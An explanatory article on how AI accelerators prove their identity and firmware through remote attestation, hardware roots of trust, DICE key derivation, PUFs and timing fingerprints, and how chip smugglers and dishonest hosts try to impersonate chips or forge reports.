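# Impersonation and message forgery against attested AI accelerators, and how hardware roots of trust resist them

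## Background: chips, verifiers, signatures and the attacker

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a data-center GPU or Google's TPU. Many recent accelerators hold a hardware-protected secret key, which they can use to sign statements identifying the chip and the firmware it runs. Remote attestation lets a distant party check such a statement without physical access to the machine. Here, impersonation means passing off one chip, machine or signer as another, and forgery means producing a message, report or log entry that a checker wrongly accepts as genuine. Attestation is meant to prevent both, but how well it does so depends a good deal on who the attacker is.

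A verifier, usually a program that the customer controls, must identify the chip it is connected to and the firmware that chip is running. To check an H100, a data-center GPU from NVIDIA, the verifier sends it a fresh random number. The GPU puts that number into a report with evidence about its own state and signs the report with its attestation key, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced this process on real H100s and found 64 measurement records in a report, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with NVIDIA's service whether the company has revoked any of them, and verifies the signature. It then compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware,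 and the GPU fails if any measurement doesn't match.

*RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the standard names for the parties. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict, for instance by handing over a secret. One organization can fill more than one role. The verdict is also a message that somebody can forge or reuse. In one arrangement, which *RFC 9334* compares to a passport, the device stores the verifier's signed verdict and presents it to one relying party after another.

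### Who needs the answer

Cloud customers rent machines they never see. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protected virtual machines, lists what a dishonest operator could do if there were no attestation: run the workload unencrypted while claiming it was encrypted, modify the code before loading it, or run a different program. The customer could not tell any of these from an honest deployment.

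A model developer has more to lose, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) has the model. A common defence is to store the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes such a system for machines that belong to strangers. Its key server checks the GPU's report, which is contained in a second report signed on the processor side. The server releases the disk key only if both reports pass, so anyone who can fake them gets the key.

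Export-control inspectors need to know where chips went. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces the controls, makes pre-license checks before a sale and post-shipment verifications after it, according to the Commerce Department's inspector general in OIG (2026). *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Smugglers also relabel chips, the researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, but a relabeled chip still carries the key inside its silicon. An inspector who recorded the device keys in that Malaysian data center could at least have asked for the same chips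 again a month later. The chips' responses would not have shown where they were, since GPU attestation does not cover physical location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Establishing location takes separate checks, which themselves rely on chip identity. Around the start of December 2026, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the US to use its chip-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

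Treaty verifiers do not exist yet, but researchers have worked out much of what they would have to do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into confirming that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. Security features built into the chips form one of its six layers of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors use unique chip identifiers to check that the right chips are present and that none is missing. Inspectors could not rely on this check if one chip could impersonate another.

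### Keys, hashes and roots of trust

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. A good one makes it infeasible to find two files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file. A measurement is the hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration, recorded at start-up.

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The signer makes signatures with the private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check them with the public key. The RSA scheme works even with very small numbers. Suppose chip 1207 reports firmware version 96 in reply to the random number 21. A toy hash could add the three numbers to get 1,324, then keep the remainder after division by 33, which is 4.

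- **Signing.** The chip's private key is 7. It computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
- **Checking.** The public key is the pair 33 and 3. The verifier computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the report. The signature is valid.

If the machine's owner changes 96 to 97 on the way, the hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, and the check fails. This example is easy to break because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key. A real RSA modulus typically has more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor one that long. Addition is also far too weak a hash. Chip 1206 with firmware 97 gives the same total as the original report, so a signature made by one chip would fit a false report about another. Many chips use elliptic curves instead of RSA,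 which changes the arithmetic but still uses a private key to sign and a public key to check.

A message authentication code (MAC) also detects tampering and is much faster to compute than a signature, but both ends share one secret key. Gu and colleagues found that software on the H100 can attach an HMAC, a common type of MAC, to commands, and that a security processor on the GPU checks it before executing them. Because either end could have produced the code, the recipient can use it to authenticate a message but can't use it to prove to a regulator who sent the message.

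An attacker can generate a public key as easily as a manufacturer can, so a verifier needs evidence of whose key it is. A certificate provides this evidence. It is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder, such as a particular GPU. The signer needs a certificate too, and so on up a chain (NVIDIA's has five certificates) until the verifier reaches a root key that it already holds and trusts.

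The random number in the H100 exchange is a nonce. Nobody could have predicted it, so a report that contains it must date from after the verifier sent it. The IETF draft specification *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) defines freshness the same way, with the nonce showing that the device generated the evidence for the current check.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects programs and data while they are in use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as a hardware-enforced isolation boundary. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that are never available to the host operating system or the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's version extends the boundary to the GPU, so that model weights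 and prompts stay protected on the processor, on its link to the GPU and in GPU memory. Attestation lets an outsider verify that the boundary is in place.

Each piece of firmware can measure the next before starting it, but nothing measures the first. Birkholz and colleagues use the term "roots of trust" for components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. In an accelerator, the hardware root of trust is the fixed boot code together with a secret in the silicon. On the H100, that secret is the device identity key, which NVIDIA burns into fuses during manufacture. If the manufacturer leaks the key or gets the boot code wrong, every later check can still pass.

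### Six attacks and the properties that stop them

| Attack | What the attacker presents | Property that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a chip | A counterfeit, a software imitation or a different chip, under a genuine chip's identity | Device authentication: a correct answer needs a private key that exists only inside the genuine chip |
| Posing as a person or organization that commands chips | Firmware, a licence or an order, under somebody else's authority | Authorization: the chip obeys only keys fixed in advance, and the rightful holders control every use of them |
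| Forging a message | A report or command that the supposed sender never produced, or an altered one | Integrity: any change makes the signature or MAC invalid |
| Replaying an old message | A genuine message from the past | Freshness: a nonce, a counter that only rises, or a trustworthy clock |
| Relaying a genuine message | A true and current answer from a device somewhere else | Binding: the statement holds for one machine, session or companion device only |
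| Altering or omitting log entries | A history with records changed, removed or never written | Tamper evidence for changes and removals; completeness, checked against an independent count, for records never written |

A nonce prevents replay attacks but not relay attacks. In a relay attack, the attacker forwards the verifier's nonce to a genuine GPU in another building and passes back the report that GPU signs. The signature is valid and the nonce is correct, but the report describes the wrong machine. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure association between evidence and the environment it describes, so that nobody can trick a verifier into accepting claims from a different and possibly more trustworthy environment.

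Attackers can often impersonate an organization without breaking any cryptography. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024) describes attackers who tamper with a signer's own software so that it signs more than the signer intended. The resulting signatures are valid and carry an authorized name, so ordinary checks do not distinguish them from intended ones. For accelerators, this is worse than one counterfeit chip, because a manufacturer may use a single key to sign the firmware for a whole product line.

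Logs have a similar weakness at the point of signing. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, catalogues 29 attacks, mistakes and trust assumptions, including the assumption that the signer is honest. In this protocol, whoever holds the signing key can sign messages under any identity and put a valid signature on a fabricated history. The remedy is for outside witnesses to countersign the log at intervals, but only if the new version is consistent with what they saw before. A rewritten history then either fails to get their signatures or splits the log in two, and the honest signer's next entry exposes the split. Witnesses don't help with events that nobody logged.

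### Two threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can do. In Gu and colleagues' threat model for NVIDIA's GPUs, the attacker may control the host operating system and the hypervisor, watch and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, try to install other firmware on the GPU, and unplug it. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its wiring.

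Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud, where the expected attacker is an intruder or a corrupt administrator and the customer relies on the operator to keep people with laboratory equipment out of the building. But security depends heavily on that assumption. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys with a probe on a server's memory bus. The assumption also fails in some purely commercial settings. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, the machine's owner is a stranger who rents it out, and there is no guarded building.

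Governance reverses the cloud threat model. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that "the users themselves could be attackers" when the purpose is to check whether a chip's owner obeys an export rule or a treaty. The owner keeps the chip for years, can open it, and decides what to plug it into. The paper borrows a scale of three adversarial contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. Covert adversaries spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught, and open adversaries spend heavily and do not care who finds out. According to CNAS, the makers of current products do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

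How much protection is enough is disputed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chips need not be tamper-proof. Commercial firms mostly attack through software, which existing defences such as signed firmware can in principle handle. Better-funded groups can buy tools to read keys from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage at the right moment. States can edit circuits with ion beams, but only one chip at a time, which is impractical for thousands of chips. Ansari therefore considers protection sufficient if cheating costs firms and better-funded groups more than compliance, and if cheating by states leaves traces that inspectors can find, which is roughly the standard of nuclear inspections.

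The point about scale is right for attacks that require work on every chip, but it is less convincing for stolen keys. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who reads the private key out of one chip and loads it onto another, which then answers location challenges from wherever the owner puts it. One extracted key works on any hardware able to run the protocol, and tamper evidence helps only if somebody examines the opened chip. How much damage one key does depends on the verifier, especially on whether it detects the same identity being used too often or in too many places.

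In governance, the verifier may also distrust the manufacturer. A cloud customer who accepts NVIDIA's root key is trusting a supplier it has already paid, but a state checking a rival's compliance might be relying on chips from the rival's own industry. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because it would affect an entire production run.

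### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes are true. O'Gara and colleagues note that if the input to a secure cryptographic module is corrupt, nobody can trust the output, however correctly the module processed it. For example, a chip with a rigged meter will sign the wrong count of operations with a valid key. The signed values can also be stale. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may have collected the values in a report long before it signed them, for instance at start-up, and the nonce dates only the signature. Even a correct and current measurement may be uninformative. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, notes that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an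 audit of the code.

A signature also cannot reveal an omission. Nine signed usage reports look the same whether or not there was a tenth. O'Gara and colleagues expect developers who want to hide part of a training run to leave some of the chips out of their reports. Detecting this requires information from outside the reports, such as a chip inventory or the building's power consumption.

A signature cannot show that its key is the only copy, because every copy of a private key produces equally valid signatures and no calculation can identify which copy made a given one. Assurance that a key is unique has to come from the history of the key and the hardware around it. Birkholz and colleagues note that a manufacturer can generate a key outside the device and copy it in, in which case the key's secrecy depends on the factory, or have the device generate the key so that the private half never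 leaves it. After that, the key's secrecy depends on how hard it is to extract. A verifier might notice a theft if one chip appeared to answer from two places at once, but a careful thief would avoid this by keeping the original chip switched off.

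## From serial numbers to keys built into the chip

Anyone who can read a serial number can copy it, but a thief has to extract a private key before copying it. Auditors still use serial numbers to check where AI servers have gone, comparing the number on a sticker with the number on an invoice. A criminal case in New York suggests that defeating this check takes little equipment.

### Labels and self-reported names

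In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men over servers worth about $2.5 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. The indictment does not name the manufacturer. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker, responded by putting two of the men on leave and ending its contract with the third.

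The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, to satisfy the manufacturer's own compliance team. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants later used the same trick for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded one defendant and a broker preparing for that inspection, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and dummies. Singh and colleagues reported that, according to officials, the stickers came from the real servers, a detail missing from the department's press release. The stickers' origin hardly matters to an inspector, because a freshly printed sticker with the right number would have passed too.

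Ting-Wei Sun, the contractor whom prosecutors identify in the surveillance footage, pleaded guilty in early October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Straits Times, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and an investigation led by its board found no evidence that current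 senior managers knew of the scheme.

A dummy with no working GPU cannot sign a nonce. An inspector who had asked each server to sign one would have exposed the dummies, unless somebody had set them up to forward the nonces to the real machines in China.

Smugglers relabel real chips too. In a separate 2025 case, prosecutors charged a New York man with hiring workers to replace the NVIDIA labels on chips with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment from the New Jersey warehouses involved.

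GPU names reported by software are no safer than stickers. A program identifies a computer's GPU through the driver and operating system, and the computer's owner controls both. This is a practical problem for networks that pay strangers for GPU time. In 2024 about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to io.net, one such network, according to its founder, Ahmad Shadid, in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Nobody else seems to have checked the figure, which Shadid gave while answering critics who doubted the network's data. The attackers hoped to collect rewards for hardware they didn't have. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* says some reportedly used virtualized GPUs that others had put up for sale. The attack needed no stolen key and no physical access to anyone else's machine.

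### A secret inside the chip

A chip that holds a private key and releases only signatures can prove its identity without revealing anything worth copying. The key commonly comes from one of two sources.

The simpler source is a set of fuses, microscopic elements that the factory can each alter once to store a single bit permanently. A row of 256 fuses can hold a random number with about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to guess. Only the fixed boot code or a dedicated cryptographic circuit can read the row, not ordinary firmware. The H100's fused device identity key is an example.

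Fuses hold their bits without power, so an attacker with a laboratory can take as long as necessary to look for them. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) names focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that could extract the keys stored on current GPUs.

The other source is physical variation in the silicon. No two transistors are exactly alike, and a physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on the differences. Static memory (SRAM) can serve as one. Each cell consists of two opposed halves and settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. In most cells, a slight mismatch between the halves produces the same value every time. The start-up pattern of a few thousand cells therefore differs from chip to chip but nearly repeats on any one chip.

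Some GPUs contain usable PUFs that their makers never advertised. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, searched ordinary PC components for such PUFs. Several components, including parts of the processors, gave patterns that were neither random nor distinctive, but the shared memory of NVIDIA GPUs gave patterns good enough to identify the hardware.

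The chip needs error correction because the pattern only nearly repeats, and one wrong bit makes a key useless. The usual method stores "helper" data at the factory. Suppose five cells start up as 10110 and the factory assigns them a secret bit of 1. It writes the bit five times, 11111, and records where the two strings differ as 01001. Years later the cells start up as 10010, with one wrong. Flipping the recorded positions gives 11011, and a majority vote recovers the 1.

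The helper data can sit in ordinary memory. Somebody who reads 01001 learns that the cells started as either 10110 or its opposite, but can't tell which, so the bit stays secret as long as the cells aren't biased towards 0 or 1. This scheme uses five cells for each secret bit and is still too unreliable for a real key. If each cell is wrong 5% of the time, the majority vote fails for about 0.12% of bits, and a 256-bit key would come out wrong at roughly one start-up in four. Real designs therefore use more cells and stronger error-correcting codes.

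With a PUF, a chip that is switched off contains no key that an attacker could find with a microscope. This advantage ends when the chip is powered on, because the key must then exist in the circuits to sign anything. An attacker who measures power use during signing can attack the key much as if it had come from fuses. The two kinds of chip look the same to a remote verifier, since both return an ordinary signature.

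### Enrolment at the factory

A verifier can rely on a key inside a chip only after a trusted party has recorded its public half. The manufacturer normally does this on the production line. A test machine powers up the chip and reads out the public key, then the manufacturer's signing server issues a certificate that binds this key to details such as the chip's model and serial number. Anyone can still copy the serial number and the certificate, but they can't use them to impersonate the chip without the matching private key.

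At enrolment, no earlier certificate exists to prove that a public key came from a real chip on the production line, so the signing server has to accept the key without that proof. A dishonest employee who submitted a key generated on a laptop would get a genuine certificate for a chip that does not exist. Manufacturers guard against this with ordinary factory security: they restrict access to the signing server, keep logs, and check the number of certificates issued against the number of chips made. An attacker who stole the manufacturer's signing key could issue certificates without access to the factory.

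A regulator could keep a separate register by reading the public key of every chip at the point of sale and storing it with the buyer's name. The register would need protection against alteration, but a leak would do little harm to the chips' identities, because nobody can sign with a public key. In the Supermicro case, inspectors could have used a register to look up which keys to ask for in the warehouse. It would not have helped against an extracted private key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting that key the main security issue for chips that report their own location.

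### A key that depends on the firmware

A fixed device key identifies the chip but not its firmware. If malicious firmware can use the key, it can sign a report that lists only approved code. The Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) addresses this by giving firmware a secret that depends on the firmware's own contents.

At power-on, the fixed boot code reads the device secret and hashes the first piece of changeable firmware. It combines the two with a one-way function, whose output is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The boot code passes the result to the firmware and blocks access to the device secret until the next restart. Each stage then does the same for its successor. If S₀ is the device secret, C₁ and C₂ are the first two stages of firmware, H is the hash and F is the one-way function, then

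S₁ = F(S₀, H(C₁))

S₂ = F(S₁, H(C₂))

and so on for as many stages as the chip has. F is typically an HMAC, with the previous secret as its key. Each stage can turn its secret into a pair of signing keys by a fixed recipe, so the same secret gives the same pair at every start-up.

An example with small numbers shows the effect of changing a single byte. Suppose the device secret is 412 and the first stage of firmware is four bytes long. A toy hash multiplies each byte by its position, adds the products and takes the remainder after division by 101. A toy version of F adds the previous secret to the hash, squares the sum and takes the remainder after division by 997.

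| Step | Original firmware | One byte changed |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage bytes | 12, 200, 7, 45 | 12, 200, **8**, 45 |
| First-stage hash | 7 | 10 |
| First-stage secret | (412 + 7)² → 89 | (412 + 10)² → 618 |
| Second-stage hash | 30 | 30 |
| Second-stage secret | (89 + 30)² → 203 | (618 + 30)² → 167 |

The second stage is identical in both columns, but its secret still changes. With real functions, the new secret would have no visible relation to the old one. In the simplest version of DICE, the factory certifies the public key derived from the first-stage secret, which is 89 here. The altered firmware gets 618 instead, and no certificate exists for the key derived from 618.

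Ordinary updates to later stages have to remain possible. When the second stage changes, the factory-certified first-stage key stays the same. It signs a certificate for the new second-stage key that includes the new hash, which a verifier can compare with the manufacturer's reference values. Because the attestation key changes with every update, it is impractical for a verifier to store one per chip. The verifier has to follow the certificates back to the first-stage key instead.

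DICE also helps a manufacturer recover from a break-in. An attacker who takes over the second stage learns its secret, 203, but can't work back to the first stage's secret, 89, if the one-way function is sound. When the manufacturer repairs the second stage, the repaired version gets a new secret that the attacker can't compute. This recovery depends on the first stage being secure. An attacker who learns 89 can combine it with the published hash of approved firmware, 30, to get 203, and then sign as a chip running approved firmware while the real chip runs something else. Repairing the first stage also changes 89, so the chip has no valid factory certificate until somebody enrols it again.

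One way to reduce the problem is to keep the first stage very small. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, derives the certified identity from the device secret in fixed boot code, and only the keys further along the chain depend on firmware. The manufacturer can then fix any of the changeable firmware without a new enrolment. Caliptra also lets the chip's owner add random data after delivery, and the chip uses it to derive a second, local identity. Someone who copied the device secret in the factory could not compute the second identity without that data.

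No version of DICE detects an attack that begins after start-up. If an intruder exploits a bug in approved firmware while it is running, the earlier stage has already hashed that firmware, so the intruder gets the approved firmware's secret.

### On the chip or beside it

A manufacturer can put the root of trust on the accelerator itself or in a separate chip nearby, and the choice affects what the key identifies. On the H100, the key is part of the GPU, so the GPU keeps its identity when someone moves it to another server, which is what an inspector of chips wants.

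Google's Titan is a chip separate from the processor. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes it as a low-power microcontroller that Google installs in servers, network equipment and other data-center devices to identify and measure them. A company that buys processors from several suppliers can put the same root of trust beside all of them instead of relying on each supplier's version. But a separate chip's attestation most directly proves only that chip's own identity. An attacker with a soldering iron might move the chip to another board, or tamper with the wires between it and the accelerator. Google controls its own buildings and may not worry much about that, but a treaty inspector who suspects the owner would have to check that the two chips still belong together.

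Caliptra is an on-chip block for data-center CPUs, GPUs and solid-state drives, with a public specification and open-source hardware code and firmware (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025). AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. Shared code should make different companies' chips behave more consistently, but a flaw in it could affect them all.

OpenTitan is an open design too, and its first product is a separate chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) reports that Chromebooks on sale contained the chip, which Nuvoton makes. lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* says that deployment in Google's data centers was under way and due later that year, and that Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's components. The project has also moved towards designs that sit inside larger chips. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the chip company Rivos announced in October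 2025 the secure provisioning of a root of trust based on one of these designs.

For accelerators, the evidence of what is actually inside shipping products is uneven:

| Design | Position | Known use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own root of trust | On the GPU | H100, with a fused device identity key |
| Titan | Separate chip | Google's servers and data-center equipment; reportedly supports the TPU v5p |
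| OpenTitan | Separate chip at first; designs for integration exist | Chromebooks; Google data centers planned for 2026 |
| Caliptra | Block inside a larger chip | Backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA; use in a particular shipping accelerator not established |

The H100 entry is the best supported, because Gu and colleagues examined working hardware. The entry for Google's TPU rests on *Silicon-Level Sovereignty (2026)*, which calls the v5p "Titan-backed". This could mean that Titan authenticates each TPU or only the machine that holds it. The same article describes Microsoft's counterpart as the Azure Boost Cerberus system. Caliptra's list of founders shows that the relevant companies are interested, but a founder may well sell accelerators that don't contain the block.

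Open designs matter most to a verifier who distrusts the manufacturer, because outsiders can read the design to look for a backdoor and can test the finished chip. Google and lowRISC have worked on such tests with the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, whose *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes the tests as identifying key vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip. But reading the design can't show that the factory built exactly that design, or that nobody kept a copy of the secrets during enrolment.

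### Fingerprints taken from outside

Users of many rented GPUs cannot request an attestation report. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, from June 2026, offers them a timing-based substitute. A GPU contains dozens or hundreds of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that run programs. Signals take longer to travel between some SMs and memory regions than between others. An ordinary program can measure these delays by having one SM at a time read from memory and counting clock cycles. The measurements form a table with a row for each SM and a column for each memory region.

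The table hardly changed during a six-hour run on a fully loaded RTX 5090, in which the program took 358 snapshots. The delay for a typical SM varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average, and every snapshot had a correlation above 0.999 with the first.

The evidence that these tables can distinguish individual chips is much weaker. A classifier using only the shape of each SM's delays assigned all 358 SMs in the test to the right card. But the two cards were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 SMs and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so counting the SMs would have been enough to tell them apart. The paper acknowledges this limitation and leaves distinguishing cards of the same model to other work.

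*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) compared two GPUs of the same model. Their average delays were almost equal, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their patterns across SMs had a correlation of only 0.63. A classifier told the two cards apart every time, even with the difference in averages removed. An hour at full load left both patterns unchanged. This is good evidence that two L40s can differ measurably, but a sample of two is too small to estimate how often another card would resemble one of them.

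The "topology certificate" is a bundle of hashes covering the program, its settings and the measurements, not a certificate in the sense used for keys. The hashes reveal later changes to the data, but no secret goes into them, so anyone can hash invented numbers. The paper treats the fingerprint as a defence against relays, because a stand-in card would produce a different table. That seems too optimistic if the host is dishonest, since the host controls the software beneath the measuring program and could try to substitute a recording of the genuine table.

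Tee and Happel designed their fingerprint with this attack in mind. Their program makes the SMs of a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and records the value that each one gets. The order of arrival depends partly on small differences in the hardware. The verifier chooses a number, the seed, that determines which thread competes on each SM and how long it waits, so a new seed gives a new fingerprint. Before sale, someone runs the program on every chip with many secret seeds and stores the results. Later the verifier sends one of those seeds and compares the answer with the stored result. It never sends the same seed twice, so an attacker can't pass the check by replaying an old recording.

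The test ran 24 rented H200s ten times on each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the enrolment record and two as later checks. The program compared each check with every enrolled run and picked the closest. It identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when it used the better match of two runs.

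These are strong results for software that needs no change to the chip, but they don't yet support a large register. With 95% confidence, the true accuracy of the two-run method could be as low as 98.5%, which would mean 150 mistakes among 10,000 chips even if identification were no harder in a larger population. It would probably be harder, because the 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs that the program might confuse, while 100,000 GPUs form about five billion. The program also always picks the closest match, even for a GPU that nobody enrolled. To reject unenrolled GPUs, the verifier needs a maximum permitted distance, and the reported accuracy does not measure how many impostors would fall within it. A smuggler with thousands of chips could look for the one that best resembles the missing chip.

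Enrolment also takes time. At eight runs per seed, a thousand seeds would occupy each GPU for nearly six and a half hours. But the chip's owner can't easily prepare all the answers in advance. If the seed is a 32-bit number, running every possible value would take one GPU almost 400 years.

A harder problem is that an attacker might produce the right answer faster than expected, or without the chip. Tee and Happel want to use the response time to limit how far away the chip can be, so a faster computation would let the owner move the chip further away. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. An owner who made the 2.9-second program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip about 2,900 kilometres further away without changing the total response time. Overclocking might do this if the faster chip still gave the same fingerprint. Tee and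 Happel acknowledge both overclocking and simulation as threats and call for repeated attempts to break the method. They also propose keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an attacker who has defeated the known ones could still be caught with a new one.

How long a fingerprint lasts is also unsettled. Tee and Happel list transport, power cycles and temperature among the conditions still to test. Drift is already a known problem in software-based identification. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026) explain in *DRAWNAPART* that browser fingerprints change over time until they become confused with others, which limits how long anyone can track a device. Their own technique fingerprints the GPU remotely.

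A less ambitious use of timing is to check a GPU's model. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* found that the H200 has two groups of 66 SMs, and that reads crossing between their halves of the cache take 31 cycles longer. The older V100 showed no such division, so a provider who billed for an H200 and supplied a V100 would have to fake that pattern. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance (2026)* uses rounding errors for the same purpose. Different GPU models round the results of a fixed series of calculations slightly differently, while cards of the same model produce the same results. This can expose work sent to a different GPU model, but it can't distinguish an inspected H200 from a smuggled one.

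With a PUF-derived key, the chip uses its variation internally to rebuild a secret, then sends a signature that anyone can check against a public key. All these external fingerprinting methods instead use the measurement itself as the answer, so the verifier must keep the enrolment records secret. Anyone who stole them could answer every challenge they contain. The verifier also can't easily prove the result to a third party, who would have to see the secret record and trust that it was genuine. A fingerprint also contains no hash of the firmware, so a match doesn't show what software the chip is running.

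*CPU-Auth (2026)* reasonably concludes that hardware fingerprints are inherently less secure than a dedicated component that stores keys, but cheaper and easier to deploy widely. Their best use may be alongside a key, because a device loaded with another chip's extracted key would still have to reproduce that chip's response to a new seed. Nobody has yet established how hard that is for the H200 method.

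## How an accelerator proves its identity and firmware to a verifier

The H100 signs attestation reports with an attestation key, which it derives at start-up from a fused secret and its firmware. The fused device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key rather than the reports themselves. NVIDIA has published only outlines of this process. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting exchanges between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU, reading the open-source parts of the software, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

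### From power-on to a verdict

Besides the units that do the AI computation, an H100 contains several small processors that start in a fixed order. An early one is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). Its permanent boot code checks that the FSP's firmware is genuine, and on some boards a separate Microchip controller also checks it. The driver, which runs on the CPU, then supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The FSP copies the first stage of that firmware, verifies NVIDIA's signature on the copy and lets it run. The first stage then loads and verifies the second. Copying before checking matters because the files start out in memory that the host can alter. If the FSP checked them there, a dishonest host could swap them between the check and the copy.

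This procedure, called secure boot, blocks firmware that NVIDIA never signed, but the verifier still has to find out which signed firmware the GPU is running. As in DICE, the attestation key changes with the firmware, and its certificate contains an identifier for that firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results that its verification software can return, includes a check that this identifier matches the report. This check prevents anyone from pairing one firmware's certificate with another firmware's report.

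The verifier begins by collecting a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Key that signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Device identity key |
| Device identity | GPU | NVIDIA's provisioner key |
| Provisioner | Driver | NVIDIA's model key |
| Model | Driver | NVIDIA's root key |
| Root | Verifier's own copy, replacing the driver's | NVIDIA's root key |

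The verifier does not have to trust the driver to deliver the provisioner and model certificates, because it checks each against the certificate above. The root certificate has none above it and is signed with its own key, so anyone can make one with NVIDIA's name on it. If the verifier accepted the driver's copy of the root, a compromised driver could supply a fake root and a complete, validly signed chain down to a key the attacker generated. The verifier therefore discards the driver's copy and uses the one installed with its own software, so the fake chain fails verification.

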